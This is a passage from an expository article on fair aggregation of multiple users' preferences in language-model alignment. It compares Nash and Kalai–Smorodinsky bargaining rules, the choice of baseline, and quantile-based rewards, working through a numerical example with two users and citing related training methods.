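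Averages can also hide unfairness. Fan and colleagues compare a coin toss that gives one of two users 1 and the other 0 with a policy that always gives both slightly less than 0.5. The coin toss is slightly better on average, but each toss leaves one user with nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore compute the product for each complete run of the system and then average the products, which favours the steady policy. Remembering the past also helps the system under this objective. In one of their examples, an assistant buys dessert for a household with conflicting tastes, and the right choice this week depends on who got their favourite last week.

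*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) suggests averaging the products when only a single run matters, and using the product of averages when the policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. A plan for one group holiday is closer to the first case, while a default model that answers the same people thousands of times is closer to the second.

### Finding the policy

How hard the computation is also depends on which of these objectives is used. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the average product over runs is hard even to approximate closely. Their proof uses a simple system that hands out indivisible items one at a time, each to one user. A good policy for that system would solve the problem of dividing the items to maximise the product of the users' utilities, which was already known to be hard.

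The product of averages is much easier to maximise. For a single prompt, each user's value is linear in the policy's probabilities. For tasks with many steps, Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, and values are linear in these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a convex set, so any blend of two of them is also possible. The logarithm of a linear function is concave (it curves downwards), and so is the logarithm of the product, which is a sum of such logarithms. Any local peak of a concave function on a convex set is also its highest point, so an algorithm that keeps climbing ends up at the best policy.

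A language model has too many possible responses to list, but developers already know how to train one on a weighted sum of rewards. They can use the implied weights by measuring each user's current gain, setting the weights to one over those gains, training on the weighted sum, and repeating. Each round must move the model only part of the way to the new best response. Suppose it moved all the way, starting from A, where the gains are 10 and 2. The weights are then 1/10 and 1/2, and the best response for that sum is C. At C the weights are 1/2 and 1/6, and the best response is A, so the method would swing between A and C forever and miss B.

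*Projection Optimization* (2025) develops a method of this general type, which turns a non-linear objective for several groups into a series of weighted-sum problems and provably converges. In a test with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two objectives, its policies came closer to a target set in four of five settings than policies from a variant of training for the worst-off group. With equal weights, the distances were 0.015 for its policies and 0.261 for the variant's. The test didn't measure the Nash product, so it supports the general method more than its use for maximising that product.

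The usual penalty for leaving the reference policy needs some care. Tripling Ben's rewards triples the product, and if the penalty stays the same size, training moves further from the reference policy than before. Taking the logarithm first avoids this:

Σᵢ log(Vᵢ(π) − dᵢ) − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

Tripling Ben's rewards now only adds the constant log 3, and the objective remains concave.

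Mandal and Gan study a system that has to learn how its environment works, and measure regret, the total shortfall from the best policy while it learns. They show that for the Nash product, even the best possible algorithm has regret that grows exponentially with the number of users, which doesn't happen when the goal is to maximise the lowest value. This result is less discouraging than it seems, because much of the growth comes from measuring regret in units of the product itself, which can reach Hⁿ for n users with rewards of up to 1 on each of H steps.

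### The same fraction for everyone

Nash's independence condition is the one that people most often give up. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two people. Let Mᵢ be the most that any policy could give user i. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every user the same fraction of their largest possible gain,

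(Vᵢ(π) − dᵢ) / (Mᵢ − dᵢ) = β,

and makes β as large as possible. Multipliers and constants cancel, as they do in range normalisation.

In the running example, Ana's largest gain is 10 and Ben's is 6. B gives Ana 70% of her largest gain and Ben 67% of his. A policy that chooses B 96% of the time and C 4% of the time is worth 6.8 to Ana and 4.08 to Ben, which is 68% of the largest gain for each.

The two rules give nearly the same result here, but they respond differently when the options change. If A is deleted, the Nash rule still picks B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes even though it never used A, because A determined Ana's largest gain, which now drops from 10 to 7. The new solution gives C about 32% of the time, and Ana's value falls from 6.8 to 5.4.

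If we put A back and add a new response, G, worth 9 to Ana and 3.5 to Ben, neither user's largest gain changes. The Nash rule switches to G, whose product is 31.5, and Ben falls from 4 to 3.5 even though the only change was an extra option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes G with C and gives Ana 7.0 and Ben 4.2, so both do better than before. For two users, the axiom that replaces independence, individual monotonicity, guarantees that if new options leave one user's largest gain unchanged, the other user can't end up worse off.

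Whether that matters more than independence depends on which changes a developer expects. A more capable model can produce responses that its predecessor couldn't, and it would be awkward if the upgrade made some users worse off. But Kalai–Smorodinsky shares a weakness with range normalisation, because its result depends on which responses the developer counts as possible.

The computation is simple when the policies are easy to describe. The developer finds each user's best policy separately, which gives the Mᵢ, then solves a linear problem for β. For a language model, the first step means training one model per user or group.

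With more than two users, equal fractions may leave room to help one user without making the others worse off. The usual fix is to make the lowest fraction as large as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This version satisfies only a weakened form of individual monotonicity. Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that no rule for three or more people can satisfy the original form together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance.

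### Two recent applications

Han, Banerjee and Sun (*Maximin Relative Improvement*, 2026) apply Kalai–Smorodinsky to prediction. One model has to serve several groups of people, and the baseline is a crude predictor, such as the average of the quantity being predicted. They measure the fraction of the possible improvement over that baseline that a model achieves for each group, and choose the model whose lowest fraction is highest.

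Their main example predicts incomes in North Dakota from age, using 2018 US census survey data. Using age can improve predictions over the baseline, a crude average, by about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. A common alternative, minimax regret, minimises the largest shortfall between any group's result and that of its own best model. It achieves 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions become worse than the baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky criterion achieves 57% for both groups. It also never leaves a group below the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the available models.

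Imbalances like this are common. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, feature and way of splitting the workers into two groups. One group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's in 26% of them, and the two were within about a quarter of each other in only 27%. However, the equal percentages in North Dakota follow from how the criterion is defined, so they are not evidence that it is better. Unlike rewards learned from different users, the prediction errors also have a common unit. Han and colleagues disregard that unit because some groups are harder to predict than others.

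Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, use only the idea behind Kalai–Smorodinsky. They train a language model to plan group trips, using rewards from other language models. They found that a judge model weighs the travellers inconsistently when asked for one overall score. In one case, changing only the order in which three travellers appeared in a plan raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5.

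Their system, DecompR, sets the weights before it evaluates any plan. Ideally, a traveller would get more weight the more they lose by joining the group instead of travelling alone. Estimating that loss takes a lot of computation, so DecompR instead gives more weight to travellers whose requirements are harder to meet, based on their hard constraints, preferences and conflicts with others. It then scores the plan for each traveller separately and adds up the weighted scores.

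Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 6,000 requests and tested it on 650 others. The average group utility was 6.17 before this training, 6.50 after training with a single overall score from a judge, and 7.07 after training with DecompR's reward. A separate measure of fairness rose from 48.1 to 49.8 with DecompR and fell to 46.4 with the overall score. The experiment doesn't show how much of this comes from the weights, because DecompR also scores travellers one at a time and checks facts with tools, and Zheng and colleagues trained no version that did these things with equal weights.

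DecompR is also not scale-invariant. Its weights depend only on the request, so unlike the Nash rule's weights, they don't shrink when a user's rewards grow. Tripling one traveller's scores would therefore triple that traveller's influence. The weighted sum assumes that a score of 7 out of 10 means the same for every traveller, which is more plausible here than usual because a single evaluation procedure produces all the scores.

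## Where does the baseline come from, and whom does it favour?

In a wage negotiation, the baseline is what would happen if the talks failed, such as a strike. Users of a language model don't negotiate, so no particular outcome follows if they disagree, and the developer has to choose a baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) faced the same problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where they applied Nash's solution to a person unsure which of several moral theories is right, treating the theories as bargainers. No fact settles what a theory would get without an agreement, so they looked for a baseline that makes the rule give acceptable answers.

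A free choice of baseline gives the developer a lot of power over which policy is chosen. The Nash rule implicitly weights each user by one over their gain, so the developer can pick any positive weights, find the policy that maximises the weighted sum, and set the baseline so that each user's gain under that policy is proportional to one over their weight. The Nash rule then chooses that policy. In the running example, a baseline of 8 for Ana and 0 for Ben makes the rule choose A, and a baseline of −1 for Ana and 5 for Ben makes it choose C. The multiplier k gave the developer the same power under the plain sum. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) describes a system that balances parties such as a bank, a loan applicant and a regulator, and lists the baseline among the system's adjustable parameters, next to the parties' weights.

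Unlike a multiplier, though, a baseline can be something people can look at and argue about. Requiring the baseline to be a policy the model could follow also helps. With the five original responses, the only such baseline that makes the Nash rule choose A every time is A itself.

The table applies the Nash rule to the running example with six baselines. It assumes that the reference policy always gives E.

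| Baseline | Worth to Ana, Ben | Nash choice | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (D) | 0, 0 | B | 7 | 4 |
| Reference policy (E) | 1, 3 | 65% B, 35% C | 5.25 | 4.7 |
| Each user's worst response | 0, 0 | B | 7 | 4 |
| Each user's worst efficient policy | 2, 2 | B | 7 | 4 |
| One of the five responses at random | 4, 3 | 95% B, 5% C | 6.75 | 4.1 |
| A random user's favourite | 6, 4 | 90% B, 10% C | 6.5 | 4.2 |

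### The current model or a refusal

The reference policy is the easiest baseline to compute. The developer samples responses from it, scores them with each user's reward model and averages each model's scores. If the users compared responses from a similar model, the reward models' training data also covers these responses best.

This baseline favours users whom the current model already suits, a form of status quo bias. Response A is worse for Ben than E, so the rule can't use A alone. Measured from E, B is worth 6 and 1, and C is worth 1 and 3. If the policy gives C with probability q and B otherwise, the product of the gains is

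(6 − 5q)(1 + 2q) = 6 + 7q − 10q²,

which is largest at q = 0.35. Compared with a refusal baseline, Ana's value falls from 7 to 5.25 and Ben's rises from 4 to 4.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves in the same direction, from 96% B to 73% B, with C making up the rest.

Training can usually improve an untrained model for every user. After a round of good training, there may be no change left that would benefit everyone, and the rule then returns the current model unchanged.

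Some training methods reset the baseline at every step. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a method that Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for training one network on several tasks. The method treats each small update as a bargaining problem between the tasks, with no update as the baseline. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a version for language models. This version computes a separate gradient for each objective and then solves for the bargaining weights. Tripling one objective's rewards triples its gradient and cuts its weight to a third, so the update stays the same. The version caps the weights to keep the computation stable, and the update is no longer scale-invariant whenever the cap applies.

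Resetting the baseline can be harmless. Peters and van Damme, in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, use the fact that moving the baseline part of the way towards the Nash solution doesn't change the solution. If a developer released a mixture of E and the Nash policy, then used it as the next baseline, the target would still be 65% B and 35% C. But small gradient steps needn't move straight towards that target, so the final policy can depend on the path they take.

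Using a refusal as the baseline avoids tying the result to the current model's behaviour. The developer can estimate a refusal's value if the comparisons include refusals, which they may not. This baseline favours users who mind a refusal least, because they have the least to gain from an answer. Almost everyone prefers an answer to a cooking question, but many users may prefer a refusal to any other response to a dangerous request, and then no policy can improve on the baseline for them.

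### The worst outcome for each user

Another candidate baseline is each user's reward for their least favourite response. Developers use it implicitly when they rescale each user's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and then multiply them. Everyone can gain relative to this baseline unless some user is indifferent between all responses. For example, choosing a random user's favourite response gives every user an expected reward above their minimum.

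The baseline is hard to estimate from comparisons if it is a response that the user almost always rejects. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that Ben rejects 99.9% of the time is 6.9 units below the alternative, and one rejected 99.99% of the time is 9.2 units below it. Telling the two apart takes thousands of comparisons involving responses that no developer wants to show people.

The result also depends on responses that nobody would choose. Response F, which revealed something private about Ben, was worth 0 to Ana and −6 to Ben. If the developer counts F as possible, Ben's baseline drops to −6, and the products become 80 for A, 70 for B and 24 for C. Counting F therefore moves the choice from B to A and lowers Ben's value from 4 to 2. This baseline favours people whose worst outcomes are mild.

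In a similar example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is torn between a moral theory that counts all animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All-animals theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Cruel experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

With only the first three applications and equal weights, the baselines are the two theories' worst outcomes, 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the fourth application, the rat experiments, lowers the first baseline to −50, and cash transfers win by 600 to 585. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it very plausible that the fourth application should make no difference. They therefore prefer to take each theory's worst outcome among efficient options only. An option is efficient if no other option is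 better under one theory without being worse under another.

The baseline can be set at each user's worst outcome among the efficient options. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, call this the nadir and describe it as the standard choice in their field. In the running example, it gives each user 2, with or without F, and the Nash choice is B. The nadir still depends on unused options if they are efficient. Deleting A raises Ben's worst efficient outcome from 2 to 4, which moves the Nash choice to an even mixture of B and C. Nash's independence condition doesn't rule out this change, because it assumes that the baseline stays fixed when options are removed.

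When there are only two options and the parties disagree about them, this baseline always leads to a lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the rule then picks each theory's favourite with probability equal to the person's credence in that theory. If A and C were the only responses, the rule would toss a coin, however much the question mattered to Ana. Taking two unrelated decisions separately leads to two coin tosses, as with separate products for each prompt, while taking them together produces a compromise that both theories rate highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the bargaining approach, because in practice people always consider decisions in small batches.

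In a 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively preferred a weighted sum of rewards normalised by their spread. The published version leaves open whether that approach is preferable.

### Random choices

*Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) imagines two Roman consuls who must agree on a policy or have one chosen by a lottery in which every policy is equally likely, so each consul compares every proposal with the lottery. In the running example, an equal lottery over the five responses averages 4 for Ana and 3 for Ben, and the rule chooses B 95% of the time and C 5%.

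Computing this baseline takes only the reward models and a list of responses. If everyone likes one listed response less than another, everyone can gain, since the lottery sometimes picks the worse one. But the baseline favours users whose preferred kind of answer appears on the list in many versions. If the list contained A in six different wordings, for example, the baseline would be 7 for Ana and 2.5 for Ben, and the choice would be 37.5% A and 62.5% B. Without a list, a uniformly random policy over all possible texts would produce gibberish.

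A lottery over users instead of responses avoids the problem of copies. This rule, which economists call random dictatorship, picks a user at random and chooses that user's favourite response. It gives every user the same chance of deciding and needs no common scale. In the example, it chooses A or C with equal probability, and this lottery is worth 6 to Ana and 4 to Ben. B alone gives Ben no gain over the lottery, so the Nash choice gives C a 10% probability.

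The Nash rule guarantees each user at least 1/n of their largest possible gain. With a refusal as the baseline, Ana gains at least 5 and Ben at least 3. Economists call this guarantee midpoint domination. Hervé Moulin showed in 1983 that the Nash rule is the only one that satisfies both midpoint domination and Nash's independence condition. The proof follows the same steps as Nash's, but the larger set now contains every non-negative pair with a sum of at most 2. Each user's largest gain in that set is 2, so the guarantee requires at least 1 for each, and only (1, 1) meets that requirement.

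But the midpoint assumes that a user gets nothing when somebody else's favourite is drawn, and users usually get something. When we added response G, worth 9 to Ana and 3.5 to Ben, the Nash rule with a refusal baseline chose it. Ben would have done better with the coin toss, which gives him 4. With random dictatorship as the baseline, the rule mixes 69% G with 31% C, and Ben gets about 4.3.

The main objection is that random dictatorship rewards users whose favourites are bad for others. Suppose we add a response H to the original five, worth 6.1 to Ben, barely more than C, and −20 to Ana. Random dictatorship then tosses a coin between A and H, which is worth −5 to Ana and 4.05 to Ben. With this baseline, the Nash rule chooses C every time, so Ana's value falls from 6.5 to 2 and Ben's rises from 4.2 to 6.

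The baseline also creates practical problems, because the developer has to train a separate policy for every user and then score it with everyone else's reward model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that the baseline isn't well defined when a user has several equally good favourites, since other users may care which one is chosen. If no policy improves on the lottery for everyone, as when only A and C are available, the rule selects the lottery itself.

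Dividing control can also be a poor outcome for everybody, which makes it easier to improve on. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes having children. If the donor divides the money equally between the theories, half pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Spending all of it on bed nets against malaria would be better according to both theories.

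### What each user could secure alone

Game theorists often use a player's maximin value, the most that the player can guarantee whatever the others do, as the baseline, on the grounds that nobody would accept less from an agreement. This makes sense when each player controls some actions, but comparison data contain no information about who controls which actions.

For a language model, there are at least two ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that all the other users control the model and use it against Ana. She would then get her worst response, so this version has the same problems as the worst-outcome baseline. It is also a strange starting point for a fair choice, because it measures each user's gains from a world in which everyone else is trying to hurt them. Another way is to assume that each user stops using the model. The baseline is then whatever they would do instead, which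 favours people who can afford another product or have an expert to ask.

A less hostile version of the baseline is the outcome when each party pursues its own interests without cooperating. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) trains a model for several objectives by first finding an equilibrium of the competition between them, then using it both as the baseline and as the starting point for maximising the product of improvements. Binois and colleagues point out that an equilibrium baseline requires dividing control of the decision among the players before bargaining begins. Users' feedback gives no basis for dividing a shared model among them in this way.

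If the baseline depends on what people would do without an agreement, threats can also affect the outcome. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) discusses a baseline Nash proposed in 1953, in which each player picks a fallback action to improve their own bargaining position. Treutlein shows that the resulting agreement can leave a player worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explores "kinder" fallback points that would make threats less useful, but presents this as an open question.

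An informal proposal for serving many users sets baselines by leaving out one user at a time, instead of assuming that everyone else is hostile. It finds the best policy for the remaining users in each case, then sets each user's baseline at the lowest value they get from any of these policies. In the running example, leaving out Ben gives A and leaving out Ana gives C, so the baseline is 2 for each and the choice is B. Each of these policies gives everyone at least their baseline, so some acceptable policy always exists. The drawback is the extra computation, because finding the best policy for each smaller group requires new baselines, found in the same way.

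### A better baseline is a stronger position

The examples follow a general pattern. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, studied what happens when one person's baseline rises while everyone else's baseline and the set of possible outcomes stay the same. Under the best-known solutions, that person doesn't end up worse off, as long as some outcome still improves on the new baseline for everyone. Bossert lists the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions among those with this property.

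Moving from D to E in two steps shows this. Raising only Ben's baseline from 0 to 3 changes the choice from B to a mix of 55% B and 45% C, which raises Ben's value from 4 to 4.9 and lowers Ana's from 7 to 4.75. Then raising Ana's baseline from 0 to 1 raises her value to 5.25 and lowers Ben's to 4.7. Ana ends up worse off than with D, even though her baseline rose, because Ben's rose too.

Thomson also found that the person whose baseline rises is not always the only one to gain. A third user with the same tastes as Ben, for example, would also benefit from Ben's higher baseline.

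The result applies less directly when the baseline is the reference policy. Training normally penalises distance from that policy, so replacing it changes both the baseline and the penalty each policy receives.

In extreme cases, the baseline can matter more than the number of people on each side. Suppose 99 users prefer response x to response y by one unit, and one user prefers y to x by one unit. If the baseline is each user's worse response and the policy gives x with probability p, the product of the users' gains is p⁹⁹(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.99. Now suppose the baseline for each of the 99 is 200 units below y. The product becomes (200 + p)⁹⁹(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0, so the policy always gives y, as the single user prefers. Moving from y to x would raise each of the 99 users' gains by only half a percent, but it would reduce the single user's gain to zero. Greaves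 and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for two options and two theories. They worry that a theory in which the decision-maker has very little credence could determine the decision.

### A constant as a hidden baseline

Some methods have a baseline without naming one. Zhong and colleagues, for example, add a constant C₀ to every reward. Before this step, a reward V lies between −BL and BL, where B limits the size of the learned parameters and L the size of the features that describe a response, and they require C₀ to be larger than BL. Since V + C₀ = V − (−C₀), their method uses the Nash product with a baseline of −C₀ for everyone, an imaginary outcome at least as bad as anything the model allows.

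The running example shows the effect. With 10 added to all rewards, the products are

- A: 20 × 12 = 240
- B: 17 × 14 = 238
- C: 12 × 16 = 192

so A is the best single response. If we triple Ben's original rewards before adding 10, they become

- A: 20 × 16 = 320
- B: 17 × 22 = 374
- C: 12 × 28 = 336

and B is the best. The choice depends on Ben's unit because the constant stays at 10 when that unit changes, whereas the reward for a real outcome would have changed with it. (Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that give a fixed response to each prompt. With mixtures, the best policy before the tripling gives A two-thirds of the time and B one-third.)

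The shift towards the plain sum as the constant grows isn't limited to two users. For each user, log(V + C₀) equals log C₀ + log(1 + V/C₀), and the last term is approximately V/C₀ when C₀ is large. Adding up over n users gives

Σᵢ log(Vᵢ + C₀) ≈ n · log C₀ + (1/C₀) · Σᵢ Vᵢ.

Because the first term is the same for every policy, the sum of values determines the ranking. The remaining error is of order 1/C₀², so it matters only when two policies have equal or nearly equal sums.

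Raising C₀ also makes the users' weights more equal. At A, the Nash rule with a refusal baseline gives Ben 5 times Ana's weight (1/2 against 1/10). With C₀ = 10 he gets 1.67 times her weight, and with C₀ = 100 only 1.08 times. In the model of Zhong and colleagues, no user's weight can be more than (C₀ + BL)/(C₀ − BL) times another's. That limit is 3 if C₀ is twice BL, and about 1.2 if it is ten times BL. BL is a worst-case bound, so typical rewards may be much smaller. The weights may then be more equal than the limit requires, which would bring the rule closer to a plain sum.

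For a given C₀, the main theorem of Zhong and colleagues gives the rate at which the learned policy approaches the best one as the number of comparisons grows. It doesn't help with choosing C₀. The choice also makes no difference to the result of their motivating example, in which two equal groups rank three options in opposite orders, with rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0. The product picks the middle option whatever C₀ is, because all three options have the same total reward and the middle one divides it equally.

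### Users who can only lose

The constant does solve a problem. If the baseline is an actual outcome, some user may prefer it to every other outcome. Suppose a third user, Cal, values a refusal at 5 and every other response at 0. With a refusal as the baseline, any policy that ever answers makes Cal worse off. The rule can't leave any user below the baseline, so the model always refuses, and Ana and Ben get 0.

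*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states the usual condition that some available outcome must give everyone at least their baseline. Here the refusal meets that condition, so the problem has a solution, but it is useless because Cal has a veto.

Other baselines give Cal some influence instead of a veto. If we measure from each user's worst response, the rule gives a refusal one time in three and B otherwise. If we measure from E, it gives a refusal one time in six, B 43% of the time and C 40%. Cal gets less in this case because Ana and Ben start from higher baselines.

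The condition that nobody end up worse off is also the reason to have a real baseline. Treutlein argues against adding up normalised utilities because doing so can leave somebody worse off than they would be without a compromise. This happened to Ben when F was on the list. Range normalisation chose A, which is worth 2 to him, while the current model's usual answer is worth 3.

Vetoes become more likely as the number of users grows, and errors in the reward models can create false ones. A user whose few comparisons happen to make the current model look ideal will appear to lose from every change. A user who can gain only a little causes nearly as much difficulty, because the rule ignores units and so guarantees them 1/n of the largest gain available to them, however small that gain is. If a user can't gain but wouldn't lose either, every product is zero, and the usual remedy is to multiply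 only the gains of users who can gain.

One response is to tolerate some losses. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) treats each preference as a player and argues that training gets stuck if no update may hurt any of them. Its method accepts an update that hurts one preference if most of the others gain enough, at least for a while. This may help training continue, but someone has to decide how much gain is enough, which again requires comparing gains and losses between users.

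Taking one product over all prompts reduces the problem without such a comparison. Cal may prefer that the model refuse this prompt and still gain overall, because better answers to other prompts can make up for the answer to this one. A user then has a veto only if they prefer the baseline on average across all prompts.

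## What happens when rewards are replaced by ranks or quantiles?

The bargaining rules measure each user's gains from a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. A rule that uses only each user's ranking of the responses needs a reference distribution (a way of drawing responses at random for comparison) instead of a baseline.

The quantile reward of response y for user i is the probability that a random reference response y′ is no better for that user:

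Fᵢ(rᵢ(y)) = Pr[rᵢ(y′) ≤ rᵢ(y)].

A quantile reward of 0.8 means that the user likes this response at least as much as 80% of the reference responses. The table gives the quantile rewards in the running example when all five responses are equally likely to be the reference response.

| Response | Ana's reward | Ana's quantile | Ben's reward | Ben's quantile | Sum of quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
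| A | 10 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| B | 7 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| E (usual answer) | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

B and C tie. Tripling Ben's rewards, adding 5 to them or squaring them doesn't change his quantiles. If g is any strictly increasing function, then g(r(y′)) ≤ g(r(y)) exactly when r(y′) ≤ r(y), so the same reference responses count as no better than y. Quantile rewards therefore have ordinal invariance for single responses.

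Extreme responses also no longer have outsized influence. Adding response F, which reveals something private about Ben, changed the winner under range normalisation from B to A. Here B and C stay tied ahead of A, and would do so even if F were worth −600 to Ben instead of −6.

However, averaging quantiles over a random policy's responses can change how a user ranks policies. Ben was indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C, but his average quantile is 0.8 for B and 0.7 for the toss. Ana preferred B to the toss, but her average quantile is 0.8 for both. Ranking whole policies instead of single responses avoids this but takes more computation.

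### The same spread for every user

If a user's rewards are continuous, reference responses essentially never tie, and a share q of them have a quantile reward of at most q. For example, a tenth have a quantile reward of at most 0.1. The quantile rewards are therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, whether the user finds the reference responses nearly interchangeable or finds some wonderful and others unbearable.

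Using quantiles therefore removes the units but assumes that everyone's preferences over the reference responses are equally strong. As with range normalisation, anyone who adds up the results has to defend that assumption.

Each user's quantiles average 1/2 over the reference responses, so if the developer draws those responses from the reference policy, that policy is worth exactly 1/2 to every user. The quantiles only compare responses with what the policy already produces, so a user whom it serves badly has the same starting value as a user whom it serves well.

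Variance normalisation gives all users' rewards the same mean and variance but does not change the shape of their distributions. In *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single outlier among 8 rewards can be as far as 2.65 standard deviations from the mean after ordinary standardisation. If the rewards are replaced by ranks and the ranks are mapped to a normal distribution, the largest possible value is 1.53. With 256 rewards, the limits are 15.97 and 2.89. A user with one extreme reaction could therefore still dominate the choice about that response under variance normalisation, but not under a rule based on ranks.

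Ties make users' influence less equal. Someone who likes half the responses and dislikes the other half has only two quantile values. If tied responses share the average of their ranks, these values are 0.25 and 0.75, with a variance of 1/16 instead of the 1/12 for a user with no ties. A user who is indifferent between all responses gives them all the same value and has no influence, but even the slightest consistent preference among them would give that user full influence.

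### Two training methods

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), use quantile rewards for a reason that has nothing to do with disagreement between users. The usual training objective, average reward minus τ times the distance from the reference policy, has a known solution for each prompt x:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/τ) over its responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A developer who knew Z(x) could train on single responses by regression, adjusting the model until τ · log(π/π_ref) equals r − τ · log Z for each one. But Z(x) is hard to estimate because rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards and τ = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰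 samples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. It doesn't need to estimate Z(x), which cancels out when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

Quantile rewards are uniform under the reference policy, so Z has a simple formula that is the same for every prompt and every reward model:

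Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/τ) dq = τ(exp(1/τ) − 1).

For each prompt, QRPO samples 1 to 20 responses from the reference policy and scores them with the reward model. It estimates the quantile reward of a training response as the share of these samples that score no higher. The resulting best policy behaves roughly like one that draws N = 1/τ + 1 responses from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, where N is 11 when τ = 0.1.

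Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. Their best Llama 8B model trained with QRPO on one chat dataset won 50.6% of its comparisons on an automated benchmark that corrects for length, against 47.7% for DPO and 49.2% for the next best method. It also passed 32.7% of tests on programming problems, against 30.2% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, the leading methods performed about equally well. Replacing rewards with quantiles evidently doesn't harm training with a single reward model, but these experiments don't test what happens when reward models disagree.

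A developer could use the average of many users' quantile rewards as the reward in QRPO, but the formula for Z would then fail because it requires uniformly distributed rewards. The average is uniform only if the users agree completely. When their tastes differ, the averages cluster around 1/2. Taking the quantile of the average would restore the formula without changing which responses rank higher.

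Poddar and colleagues were dealing with many users when they replaced raw rewards by probabilities of being preferred, in 2024. Their scaled reward is

average over y′ of σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y′)),

where y′ comes from a sample of the options in the data. This is a softened quantile. The exact quantile counts a comparison as fully won or fully lost, while the softened one counts a narrow win as only a little more than half.

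The softened quantile lies between 0 and 1, but it still depends on the user's unit. In the running example, the softened quantiles add up to 1.25 for A, 1.35 for B and 1.29 for C, so B wins. If we divide all of Ben's rewards by 10, his softened quantiles all fall between 0.43 and 0.57, and A wins with 1.37 against 1.23 for B. A user's softened quantiles approach the exact ones as their rewards grow, but all approach 1/2 as their rewards shrink, so the user loses influence. Since small learned rewards can mean that a user is careless or indifferent, the method takes some influence away from careless labelers.

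In an appendix, Poddar and colleagues compare four ways of scaling rewards on a simulated maze, where users want an agent to go to different places. Softened quantiles gave the highest success rate. Dividing rewards by their maximum worked tolerably, and in a second task, with a robot arm, it did about as well. Dividing by the average reward was worse than not scaling, probably because the zero point is arbitrary, so the average can be close to zero, which inflates the rewards, or negative, which reverses their order. All the users were simulated, and the policy adapted to whichever user it faced. The comparison shows that a common scale helps one training run serve many users separately, but it doesn't test averaged quantiles as a way of choosing one policy for all of them.

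### Tests on people and tests on tasks

In earlier work on recommender systems, *Flatter is better* (2019) converted each user's ratings into percentiles before computing recommendations, to correct for users who rate nearly everything highly. This improved the ranking of items in four real-world datasets. The aim was again to serve each user separately.

*ReasonEdit* (2026) comes closer to a collective choice. Its annotators gave scores from 1 to 5 to written critiques of edited images. The method converts each annotator's scores to percentiles, averages the percentiles for each critique across annotators, and trains a reward model on the averages. But the annotators had practised on shared examples and followed a detailed rubric, so percentiles here mostly correct for differences in how they used the scale and don't have to resolve a conflict of values.

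*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a form of variance normalisation, not quantiles, to handle groups of users whose preferences differ. It compares each reward with the average and spread of all earlier rewards for the same preference group.

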